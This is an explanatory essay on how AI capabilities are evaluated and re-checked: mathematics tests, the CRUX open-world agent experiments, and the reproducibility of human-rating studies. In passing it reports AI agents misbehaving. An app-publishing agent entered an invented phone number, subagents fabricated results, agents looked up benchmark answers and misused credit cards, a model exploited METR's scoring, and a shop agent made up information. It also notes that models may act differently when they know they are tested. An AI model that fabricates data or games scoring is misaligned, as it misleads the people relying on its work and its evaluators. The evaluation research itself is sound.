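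After the contestants had finished, the companies received the problems and had to answer within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says the organisers marked its solutions and that the rules forbade human help. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) says the ban covered hints, edits and choosing between solutions. It adds that the companies had not published enough about their computing resources or number of attempts for an independent comparison. A system that made thousands of attempts and chose among them automatically would have kept to these rules.

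Six problems are also a very small sample, so a system that solves 80% of such problems would get a perfect score about a quarter of the time. Because olympiad problems have short, elegant solutions that good students can find in hours, even a perfect score is little evidence that a system can do research that takes months.

### Official marking and a company's own claims

Deedy Das, an investor, gave four leading models the 2026 olympiad problems and reported that each scored 42 points. His result is consistent with the official ones, but the problems were public by then, and no independent grader marked the proofs.

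OpenAI's first attempt at First Proof shows that a company's candid assessment of its own results can still be wrong. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on the February questions. OpenAI first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one after reading the official comments and other mathematicians' analysis.

OpenAI also disclosed a good deal of human involvement. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The model was still in training, so later attempts came from a stronger version. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation, and did not say how much computing it used. Scientific American reported that several outside entries seemed to come from week-long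 dialogues between people and AI, which makes it impossible to say how much of the mathematics the AI did.

The later batches avoided this because the organisers controlled the runs and published the costs. First Proof accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests, but it doesn't use the donations to pay its editors or directors.

A published budget also lets others catch or correct mistakes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. The evaluators had priced Astra's work at an older model's rates, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. They disclosed the error and excluded a third solution because it had cost $405.

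### What others can check once the answers are out

The organisers of a sealed test can use it only once, because publishing the answers exposes it to contamination.

Other mathematicians can still grade the same proofs again. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) links to the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the harness code. A second panel could test whether it would also award nine passes, and anyone could check the logs to see whether a system had looked up something it shouldn't have. Anyone can recalculate forecasting scores from a dated record of every probability.

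Repeating the test is harder once the answers are public. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a harness called Ansatz that worked on the October problems after the answers had been published. Its makers kept it offline and removed the authors' descriptions of their solutions from the input. A second language model then compared its results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. A score obtained this way isn't comparable with the official ones. When a problem states the theorem and asks for a proof, matching the statement doesn't show that the proof is correct, as the invented citation in the geometry problem showed.

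Rerunning the original systems offline could still show how much their results vary between attempts, if the same model versions remain available. That variation is unknown for First Proof because each system had one try.

A new batch of problems is a better test of the conclusion. ProofCouncil finished ahead of OpenAI's model used alone in both June and October, although the October test had different problems and newer models. The ranking has therefore been more stable than either system's score, but one organisation ran both tests and the margins were small. First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027, and another group of mathematicians could write its own problems to check the ranking.

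## Single long tasks in the real world: CRUX and open-world evaluations

An open-world evaluation gives an AI agent one long job, or a few, usually involving real websites, businesses or customers. People may help when something unrelated to the ability being tested gets in the agent's way, and the evaluators study how the agent worked as well as what it produced. In First Proof, by contrast, nobody could help the systems, and the referees judged only the finished proofs.

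Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They also launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that runs such evaluations regularly. They want these evaluations to complement benchmarks, not replace them.

### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions. The table applies them to a typical benchmark and to CRUX's first experiment, in which an agent had to publish an iPhone app:

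| Dimension | Typical benchmark | CRUX's first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Apple's real App Store and its reviewers |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | A process that usually takes several days |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One |
| Human intervention | Setting up the test | Help with obstacles during the run |
| Method of evaluation | One average score | Whether the app was published, plus a close study of the logs |

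No single dimension decides whether something is an open-world evaluation. An experiment in which agents wrote a compiler counts even though it ran in a closed environment, because it was one long task and people studied the result in detail. GDPval nearly qualifies, but its graders look at finished work and not at logs of what the agent read, wrote and did. Kapoor and colleagues count putting an agent to work on a real job as an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly documents what the agent did.

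### Why a benchmark score can be too high or too low

A benchmark can overstate ability because if a task is precise enough for a computer to mark, developers can also train on it. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work. Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that software maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

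A benchmark can also understate ability. An agent that can otherwise book a flight may fail because the website shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Evaluators can't clear such obstacles by hand across hundreds of tasks or afford to spend $1,000 on each one. They also usually report average scores, which are weak evidence of what an agent can do with plenty of money and some help.

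Suppose an agent has the skill to do 80 of 100 web tasks. CAPTCHAs stop it on 30 of these, but it passes 10 of the other 20 because it saw close copies in training. It scores 60, and nobody can tell from that score alone whether it overstates or understates the agent's skill.

Open-world evaluations are better at removing obstacles for the agent than at ruling out the effects of training for the task. A person can solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, but a company can still train its models to build apps or compilers. Experts can better guard against an inflated result by inspecting the finished product and trying to use it.

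### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues chose a simple app because they already knew that agents could write code. They wanted to know whether an agent could handle the publishing process, which requires a developer to sign the app with Apple's certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, answer questionnaires and deal with Apple's reviewers. The agent would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store. The team also counted how often the agent needed help that a better one would not have needed.

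The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran in OpenClaw, a harness that can control a web browser and keep an agent running for days. The agent had full control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The team left most of OpenClaw's settings alone, but had it wake the agent every five minutes instead of every 30. Setting everything up took about eight hours of staff time and $50.

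The researchers first did two dry runs to find faults in the harness. They ended both before the agent submitted anything, to avoid wasting Apple's time. When a command froze because macOS was waiting for permission, the agent took a screenshot and clicked "Allow".

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

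### Two errors and a bill for $1,000

People intervened five times. Three of these were because of Apple's rules. The agent couldn't log in to the developer account or approve security prompts that Apple reserves for humans, and the team had to tell it to get approval before releasing the app. Another time, someone restarted OpenClaw after it crashed. Kapoor and colleagues don't count these four interventions against the agent.

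The fifth was the agent's fault. It couldn't find login details the team had already given it, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those details. The agent searched its notes, found a stored access key instead, and carried on without logging in.

Nobody noticed the other error at the time, so nobody helped the agent fix it. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, along with a sound switch that does nothing and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so its approval is weak evidence of quality.

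Building and submitting the app cost about $25. The other $975 or so was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to subagents (extra copies of the model that do smaller jobs) and kept shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

### Telling the agent about the test

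Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help, but that it was free to ask people to solve CAPTCHAs. Without these instructions, the agent might have avoided asking for help even when it should.

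CRUX gives two reasons for telling agents that they are being tested. First, capable models will probably work it out anyway, particularly since CRUX publishes its plans and results online. Second, an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test.

The second reason applies to a success but not to a failure, because a model that knows about a test might hold back. It also doesn't apply to how the agent behaves during the task. The agent knew that unnecessary requests would count against it, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to invent a phone number instead of asking for one. The run shows that an agent can invent data in this situation, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Running the task several times with the warning and several times without it would help answer that.

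### What one success proves

Kapoor and colleagues defend experiments with a sample of one on the grounds that evaluators need large samples to measure average performance, but not to find out what an agent can do at its best. They are right on this narrow point. If an agent has published an app, then agents can publish apps, even if the next hundred attempts fail.

But one success says very little about how often an agent would succeed. An agent with a true success rate of only 5% would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 20, so the result is compatible with almost any rate above that. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend also reporting the success rate for a given budget or the chance of at least one success in k attempts where possible. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that chance is

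1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a success rate of 10%, ten attempts would produce at least one success 65% of the time.

A low success rate is enough for some purposes. CRUX was meant to give early warning of spam, and a spammer can try again after a failure. At $25 per submission and a 10% success rate, each published app would cost $250 on average, plus a little for checking on its progress. Kapoor and colleagues therefore told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it. A company that wanted to use an agent to release its apps would need a much higher success rate and would have to measure it.

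The claim also covers only what the agent did. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so nobody knows whether the agent could have answered them. The team had already created the accounts, and the app was simple. The run supports the claim that an agent can publish a simple app with prepared accounts and occasional help, but not the broader claim that it can do an app developer's job.

Readers also need to know how many attempts went unreported. If 20 teams each try something with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and people may hear only about that one. The success would be real, but it would make agents look more dependable than they are. This is less of a concern for CRUX's result, because the team reported both dry runs, neither of which reached Apple.

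### Why one run can't rank two models

A second run is much less likely to confirm a claim that one model is better than another. Suppose model A publishes an app in 60% of attempts and model B in 40%. If a team runs each model once, there is a 36% chance that only A succeeds and a 16% chance that only B does. The other 48% of the time, both succeed or both fail. If two teams each ran this comparison, both would find A ahead only 13% of the time.

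To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two models, a team would need about 95 runs of each. At $1,000 a run, this would cost about $190,000. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other.

### A compiler and a shop

Two earlier experiments by Anthropic show how much depends on what evaluators claim. Kapoor and colleagues include both in their survey of open-world evaluations.

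In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, a widely used compiler. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines of code, fixing one bug tended to break something else. An early complaint on the project's public page was that the compiler failed to compile "hello world", the simplest program beginners write.

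Enthusiasts and critics drew opposite conclusions because they were judging different things. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can work productively on a well-specified program for two weeks, but poor evidence that they can write a compiler people should use. Kapoor and colleagues think the argument would have been clearer if Anthropic had said in advance which of these it was testing. One advantage of a compiler as a task is that other people can test the finished program without repeating the $20,000 run.

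Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, is harder to check. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money because the agent planned poorly, made up information and gave excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the shop made a weekly profit, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked the agent into giving products away.

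The second phase shows that an agent can run a shop at a profit for some weeks, but not how much of the improvement came from better models, because the locations and customers changed too. Nobody can rerun those weeks with the old model. The same agent might lose money in another shop with less generous or more cunning customers.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues planned to publish a new CRUX evaluation every month or two. A study of AI research followed in July 2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

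One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other required building an alarm that goes off when a model that classifies tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments on graphics processors, and eventually six days to work.

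The authors scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents gave up on promising ideas too soon. The agent working on the alarm dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that signals inside the model could not help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that a few failed attempts don't prove that.

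Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the paper and reviewed it. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Because both papers were poor, the results don't show whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research or would have rejected any paper.

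### Would other graders agree?

Kirgis and colleagues used the original authors because ordinary conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. Blind reviewing also lets a company submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

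The authors knew the questions extremely well, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The graders are also co-authors of the CRUX study, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and invite other experts to judge the material they have released.

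Scores of 1 and 2 are well below 4, the score for "borderline accept", so a modest bias wouldn't change the verdicts. A stronger check would mix the agents' papers with human drafts on the same questions and give them to experts who don't know which is which.

### What held up with another model

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. The main finding therefore held with a different model and harness, although the same team ran the study and repeated only one of the two questions.

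The Opus agents had spent less than half of their $3,000 when they finished. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of its budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues count both as poor management of resources. That is fair, but the label covers opposite behaviours, so a company that wanted to fix the problem would have to encourage one agent to spend more and the other to slow down.

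The reply about existence proofs doesn't help with a negative result. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, two failures out of two would be compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. A rate that high is implausible, because the papers fell far short and the agents failed in similar ways. But two questions are a narrow basis for a claim about AI research as a whole. The AI as Normal Technology team titled its own summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which is a broader claim than two questions can support, although the team calls the findings tentative in the text. Nguyen's objection to the alarm paper applies here too, since a few failed attempts don't prove that something can't be done.

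### Conditions that don't stay the same

Other teams can't recreate the conditions of these experiments. Apple may change its rules or assign a stricter reviewer. An agent with internet access may find an answer online instead of working it out, and there is more for it to find each year. Publishing CRUX's results adds to this problem, since a later agent could read how the first one got its app approved. The warning to Apple could instead make the task harder for later agents if Apple responds by tightening approval.

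If a newer model succeeds next year where an older one failed, the cause may be the model itself or changes to the internet or at Apple. A team would need to test the old model alongside the new one to tell.

Human help makes it harder to judge how much credit an agent deserves. The agent that lost its login details found the access key itself, but only after a person had told it to look for something it already had, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered alone.

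Human help matters less when the agent still fails. In the research study, people fixed a fault in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. The authors still rejected both papers, so the extra time and advice can't have made the agents look better than they were. The fault in OpenClaw is a more serious concern because it forced the harness to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this affected the verdicts, because the papers were similarly weak despite the difference in restarts.

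Kapoor and colleagues recommend allowing help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and recording exactly when, why and how people gave it. For the lost login details, a useful record would include the agent's request, the person's exact reply and what the agent did next. Readers could then decide whether to count the episode as a failure. A similar record of the crash would also be useful, since they admit that blaming OpenClaw and not the agent was a judgement call.

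### Logs too long to read

Without the logs, the app experiment would look like a success. The invented phone number and the agent's decision to make its checks cheaper appear only in the logs. Logs are useful for ordinary benchmarks too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes using language models to help inspect logs from 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. Some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards when booking flights.

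Logs from a long task are difficult to read because they can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading them, describes one run from CRUX's shadow evaluations in which the agent produced 13 million tokens and used subagents 79 times. The subagents generated 89% of the text, so someone who read only the main agent's log would miss most of it. The CRUX team spent over a hundred hours on the logs from its research study, according to AI as Normal Technology.

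Even a careful reading can miss problems. Reviewers didn't notice the phone number until a later round of review, and Kapoor and colleagues now recommend having a second agent watch for such problems during the run. In the research study, reviewers found five cases in which subagents had made up or misrepresented results. The main agent had caught all five before they reached the final papers, but everyone may have missed others.

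Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish their logs. Other researchers still couldn't repeat the run, but they could check the original analysis and look for things it had missed. Publication sometimes has to wait, as when Kirgis and colleagues held back the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the human authors' paper was still unpublished. Evaluators also need to remove passwords and similar secrets first, such as the access token that one of the research agents saved among its project files.

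If the logs were published, researchers could also test the analysis. Members of the CRUX team disagree about why the research agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into their first conclusions. Two groups could read the same logs separately, label each failure using written definitions, and report their inter-rater agreement. If they agreed on what the agents did but not on why, readers could trust the description of the failures more than the explanation.

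## Running someone else's evaluation again: evidence and reporting rules

Independent teams have rerun very few of the evaluations described so far. The evidence is much better for an older kind of study, in which people rate text produced by language systems, such as summaries or paraphrases. Anya Belz of Dublin City University and her colleagues started ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories repeat published studies of this kind. Many of the results appeared in ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which teams rerun an evaluation and report how their results compare with the original.

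### From 177 papers to six experiments

To find studies to repeat, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*) searched a leading conference and a leading journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 containing the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177 papers and excluded 61, mostly because these reported no new human evaluation, and in a few cases because a rerun would have cost more than $2,000 or required specialists such as doctors.

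Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for a rerun. The team therefore emailed the authors to ask for the texts the raters had seen, the form they had filled in, and details of who they were. The replies reduced the number quickly:

- For 71 papers, nobody replied.
- For 16, the authors couldn't supply the texts or the form. Most often they had left the university, usually after a graduate degree, and the files no longer existed. Some companies withheld them for business reasons.
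- For eight, the correspondence stalled.
- One paper's experiment turned out to be too different from the rest.
- For 20, the authors supplied enough to continue.

Those 20 papers contained 28 experiments, and eight of these were still missing information after several rounds of questions. The remaining 20 experiments came from 15 of the 116 papers (13%).

Belz and colleagues chose six experiments that differed in the number of raters, their training and the difficulty of the task. Five had flaws, including wrong scores in the published paper, software that failed to shuffle the items, and a final score that relied on one preferred rater instead of an average. Some researchers had also removed raters who failed improvised attention checks but kept the work those raters had already done. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* reports at least one flawed experiment in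 every paper the project systematically selected. In some cases, the code loaded the wrong texts.

Because an exact repeat of a flawed experiment would repeat the flaw, the project's researchers decided to standardise the experiments, correct them where necessary, and have two laboratories run each one.

A second check suggests that the first search's poor result was typical. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, took a random sample of 20 papers and found both the texts and the form for only one of them (5%). The number of raters was clear for 14 of the 26 experiments in these papers, and the instructions to raters were clear for three.

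More recent papers still leave out a lot. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people rated longer texts. Only about half included guidelines for the raters or justified the choice of qualities to rate, and very few calculated in advance how many ratings they needed. The coders gave credit for any information, however incomplete, so these figures are generous.

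Human ratings are also becoming less common. In Mei and colleagues' data from EMNLP, a large language-processing conference, the share of papers on longer texts that used human ratings fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. AI judges seem to be replacing them. But researchers usually validate an AI judge by comparing it with human ratings, so if nobody can repeat the human study, the evidence for the judge is weak too.

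### Three ways to compare two runs

ReproNLP compares an original study and its rerun in three main ways. The first is the closeness of the scores, which it measures with a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples, CV*. With only two runs, this is almost exactly the gap between the scores as a percentage of their average:

CV* ≈ 100 × |first score − second score| / average of the two scores

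Calculating CV* requires first shifting the scores so that the scale starts at zero. In one study, people rated the readability of computer-generated questions about children's stories from 1 to 5. One system scored 4.71 originally and 3.85 in a rerun. Subtracting 1 from each gives 3.71 and 2.85, which produce a CV* of 26. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) classes values up to about 10 as good, values from 10 to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor.

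The second measure is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight-line relationship, while Spearman's uses only the order of the systems. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the systems are in the same order in both sets, and −1 means the order is reversed.

The third is the share of findings that the rerun confirms. ReproNLP treats each pair of systems as one finding and checks whether the same system comes out ahead. The same two runs can do well on one measure and badly on another:

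| What people judged | Mean CV* | Spearman correlation | Findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions for children | 25.9 (medium) | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Summaries of long documents, first rerun | 43.5 (poor) | 1.00 | 1 of 1 |
| Summaries of long documents, second rerun | 23.3 (medium) | −1.00 | 0 of 1 |
| Number of repetitions in a text | 149.7 (poor) | 0.82 | 11 of 15 |
| Clarity of short texts | 3.4 (good) | 0.84 | 12 of 15 |

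In the readability rerun, the raters were harsher on all three systems but ranked them in the same order. By contrast, of the two reruns of the summary study, the second came closer to the original scores but reversed the ranking.

Belz and Thomson argue that in many contexts the pairwise rankings matter most. This is right if the study is meant to choose a system, but counting pairs treats a swap between two nearly equal systems like the reversal of a large lead. In the summary study, the two systems' average ranks (lower is better) were 1.38 and 1.57 originally, and 1.49 and 1.46 in the second rerun. With only about 30 items per system, a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, so this rerun failed to confirm the original winner but gave little reason to prefer the other system.

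Three of the clarity study's 15 findings failed to replicate in a similar way. The original differences between those pairs were 0.03, 0.13 and 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. A fairer count would include only the differences that the original study could distinguish from chance.

CV* can also mislead. In the study of repetitions, the original raters found none in the texts of some systems, while the new raters found between 9 and 13. This gives a CV* of 199, the highest possible value for two runs, but CV* would also be 199 if the new raters had found only one repetition.

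A rerun that ranks systems in the same order as the original is stronger evidence when there are more systems. A random order would match the original half the time with two systems, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four.

### How often the conclusion held

The early results were poor. Belz and colleagues looked at five reruns from before 2023 whose rankings could be compared with the originals, and in each one the order changed on at least one quality the raters had judged.

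Later rounds had better results. The project's partner laboratories reported 14 reruns in 2024, and six confirmed every pairwise ranking. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight more, of which five confirmed every ranking, bringing the total to 11 out of 22. Across both rounds, 116 of the 154 pairwise rankings (75%) held, compared with about half if the order were random.

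These experiments came from authors who had kept their files and answered emails, so 75% is probably too high for the field as a whole. It may be too low for large differences between systems, because it counts near-ties as failures.

Two studies reproduced unusually well in 2025. One compared summaries written in a different language from the source text. Its rerun, with seven raters, confirmed all six pairwise rankings of the four systems, and the mean CV* of 1.1 was the lowest that ReproNLP had recorded for any human evaluation. The other compared paraphrases. Two laboratories reran it with 120 raters each, and both confirmed all six pairwise rankings of its four systems. On a scale from −100 to +100, no system's score moved by more than about seven points.

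Two reruns of the same experiment can also disagree with each other. In two reruns from 2024, each laboratory had three people rank explanations for fact-checking verdicts. One laboratory confirmed all three of the original findings, while the other confirmed only one. Both also tried to recalculate the original scores from the raw responses, but neither could match the published figures or the other laboratory's figures.

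In 2025 Belz and colleagues gave three of the disputed tasks to language models to see which human run the results would agree with. On scientific definitions, the models' results agreed with the original study rather than its rerun. On summaries, the original winner came out ahead, but only by 1.33 to 1.35, which is too close to settle the disagreement. On the third task, the results fell between those of the two human runs. Even clear agreement would be weak evidence, because the models may share a bias with one group of raters.

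Belz and colleagues also list 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025. By their thresholds, eight had good agreement between scores, 13 medium and five poor. Studies with at least seven raters did well, with a CV* below 23 in all but one case. The two worst results came from tasks in which people had to count things. Asking people to compare texts gave closer scores than asking them to rate each text on its own, with an average CV* of 16 compared with 23.

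These patterns are only suggestive, because the project could not vary one feature at a time. For example, studies with many raters often also had simple questions. But the case for more raters also follows from the way errors combine.

### Raters, items and the margin of error

If every rater judges both systems' answers to every item, the average gap between the systems has a variance of

a/raters + b/items + c/(raters × items)

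The standard error is the square root of this sum. The first term comes from the raters, because some favour system A more than others do. The second comes from the items, because A may be better at some questions than at others. The third covers everything else, such as one rater's dislike of a particular answer or a lapse of attention.

For example, take a = 0.04, b = 0.09 and c = 0.25. With five raters and 100 items, the variance is 0.008 + 0.0009 + 0.0005, so the standard error is about 0.097. The raters' tastes account for 85% of the variance.

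| Raters | Items | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.078 |

Adding ten times as many items hardly reduces the error, because the same five people judge them all, but using four times as many raters nearly halves it. Even if the team can collect only 500 ratings, 20 people judging 25 items each give a more precise result than five people judging 100 each.

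For a fixed total of N ratings, the best number of raters is √(aN/b). Here that gives about 15 raters and 33 items. If raters have nearly identical tastes, a is small and the money is better spent on more items. A pilot study can provide rough values for all three quantities.

A common mistake is to analyse 500 ratings as if each came from a different person rating a different item. In the first row, that would give a standard error of 0.028 instead of 0.097. A gap of 0.1 would then look highly significant, although it is only about one standard error from zero. A second team with five new raters could easily find a gap in the opposite direction.

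Published advice on how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items seems contradictory. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets and found that, for the same total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could be more reproducible than rating more items fewer times each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

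One possible explanation is that the first term of the formula depends on the number of different raters, not the number of ratings per item. Extra ratings from new people reduce this term, but extra ratings from the same few people add little and force the study to cover fewer items.

### What current guidance covers

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators to start with the claim they want to support. To show what a system can do at its best, they should use the strongest credible harness and a realistic budget. To compare systems, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a relevant attacker could make. ARC Prize applies the same logic in using two harnesses.

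The playbook also covers checks for misleading results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting the scoring, and the estimate dropped to about six hours. A second team that skipped this review would get a figure about twice as high from the same runs.

Token budgets can matter as much. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

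This advice is useful for tests of agents but barely covers human raters. The playbook's reporting list includes the harness, the cost and the number of attempts, but not the number of raters, their instructions or a margin of error. OpenAI also wants evaluators to include a baseline run of its models in Codex, its own agent software. That is reasonable for predicting what its customers will get, but it also means that the company under test chooses the harness for that run.

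Standards for human baselines fill part of this gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires evaluators to report how many people were in the comparison group, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use. Evaluators also have to report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If they have no human baseline, they have to explain why and offer another point of comparison. Readers can then tell, for example, whether an AI described as "better than humans" outperformed specialists with internet access or students without it.

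Both documents mainly govern what evaluators report afterwards. Preregistration could have prevented the improvised attention checks that ReproHum found, because the researchers would have needed an exclusion rule from the start. It would not have caught the code that loaded the wrong texts, but a small pilot might have if someone had compared the texts on screen with the original files.

Even a detailed report may not be enough for another team to repeat an evaluation. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a rerun of a study on detecting translation errors. The original paper explained the experiment precisely, but the new team had difficulties and needed strong support from the original authors to finish.

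ReproHum uses a standard datasheet for human evaluations called HEDS. Belz and colleagues found that authors can believe they have answered every question on it and still leave room for misunderstanding. They suggest having someone outside the team fill it in and seeing where that person gets stuck. This is a better test than a checklist that authors complete about their own work. Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely audit such checklists.

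### A protocol for a small rater study

This plan is for a team that wants to know whether people find system A's short answers about tenants' rights easier to follow than system B's. Twenty people each compare 100 pairs of answers. At about a minute per pair, this takes each person less than two hours, which the team splits into two sessions to limit tiredness.

| Part of the study | Must stay fixed | May vary in a rerun |
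|---|---|---|
| Claim | A's answers are easier to follow, and 0.2 is the smallest lead that matters | Nothing |
| Answers | The saved text of all 100 pairs | Nothing in the first rerun; a later one can use new questions |
| Raters | 20 adults who are fluent in English, are new to the study and pass a practice round | The individuals, where they live and who recruits them |
| Question | "Which answer is easier to follow?" with the options left, right and no difference | The look of the page |
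| Order | Software shuffles the pairs and the sides separately for each rater | The order each rater gets |
| Exclusions | If a rater fails two of five hidden checks, the team deletes all their ratings and recruits a replacement | The number of raters who fail |
| Pay | A fair hourly rate for the place where the raters live | The amount |
| Analysis | The same code, which treats raters and items as separate sources of error | Nothing |

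Each vote for A counts +1, each vote for B −1 and each tie 0, so the average is A's lead. If a pilot gives the values of a, b and c used above, the standard error is 0.055 and the 95% interval extends about 0.11 on either side. The team can then write down in advance how it will interpret a second run:

- **A lead above 0.11 confirms the finding**, because the whole interval is above zero.
- **A lead below 0.09 counts as disagreement.** The interval then excludes a lead of 0.2 and does not establish that A is ahead at all.
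- **A lead between 0.09 and 0.11 leaves the question open.**

The two runs can also differ in the size of the lead they find. When new raters judge the same answers, the two leads should differ by less than 0.13 in 95% of cases if chance is the only cause. If the first team finds a lead of 0.30 and the second finds 0.14, the gap is larger than that, so the second run confirms that A is ahead but doesn't confirm the size of its lead. The teams should then look for a difference in their raters or procedures.

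If A's true lead is 0.2, a study of this size will confirm it about 95% of the time, and two teams with separate raters and questions will both confirm it about 91% of the time. If each team has only five raters, the chance that both confirm it falls to 29%. The small number of raters may therefore be enough to explain many failed reruns of small studies.

The question is narrow because these raters, like Arena's voters, may miss factual errors. Showing that A gives better legal advice would require a separate study with housing lawyers, who would probably take longer over each answer.

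### When the model is no longer available

A second team needs only the saved answers to follow this protocol, so it can do so even if both companies have withdrawn their models. The loss of old files badly hampered ReproHum's search because repeating an evaluation depends on such records. Storing 200 short answers costs almost nothing, and they may be impossible to recover once a model is retired.

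A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a ranking may depend on which answers people judged. If the original team generates several answers to each question while the model is available and saves them all, later teams can have people judge a different set and check whether the ranking changes.

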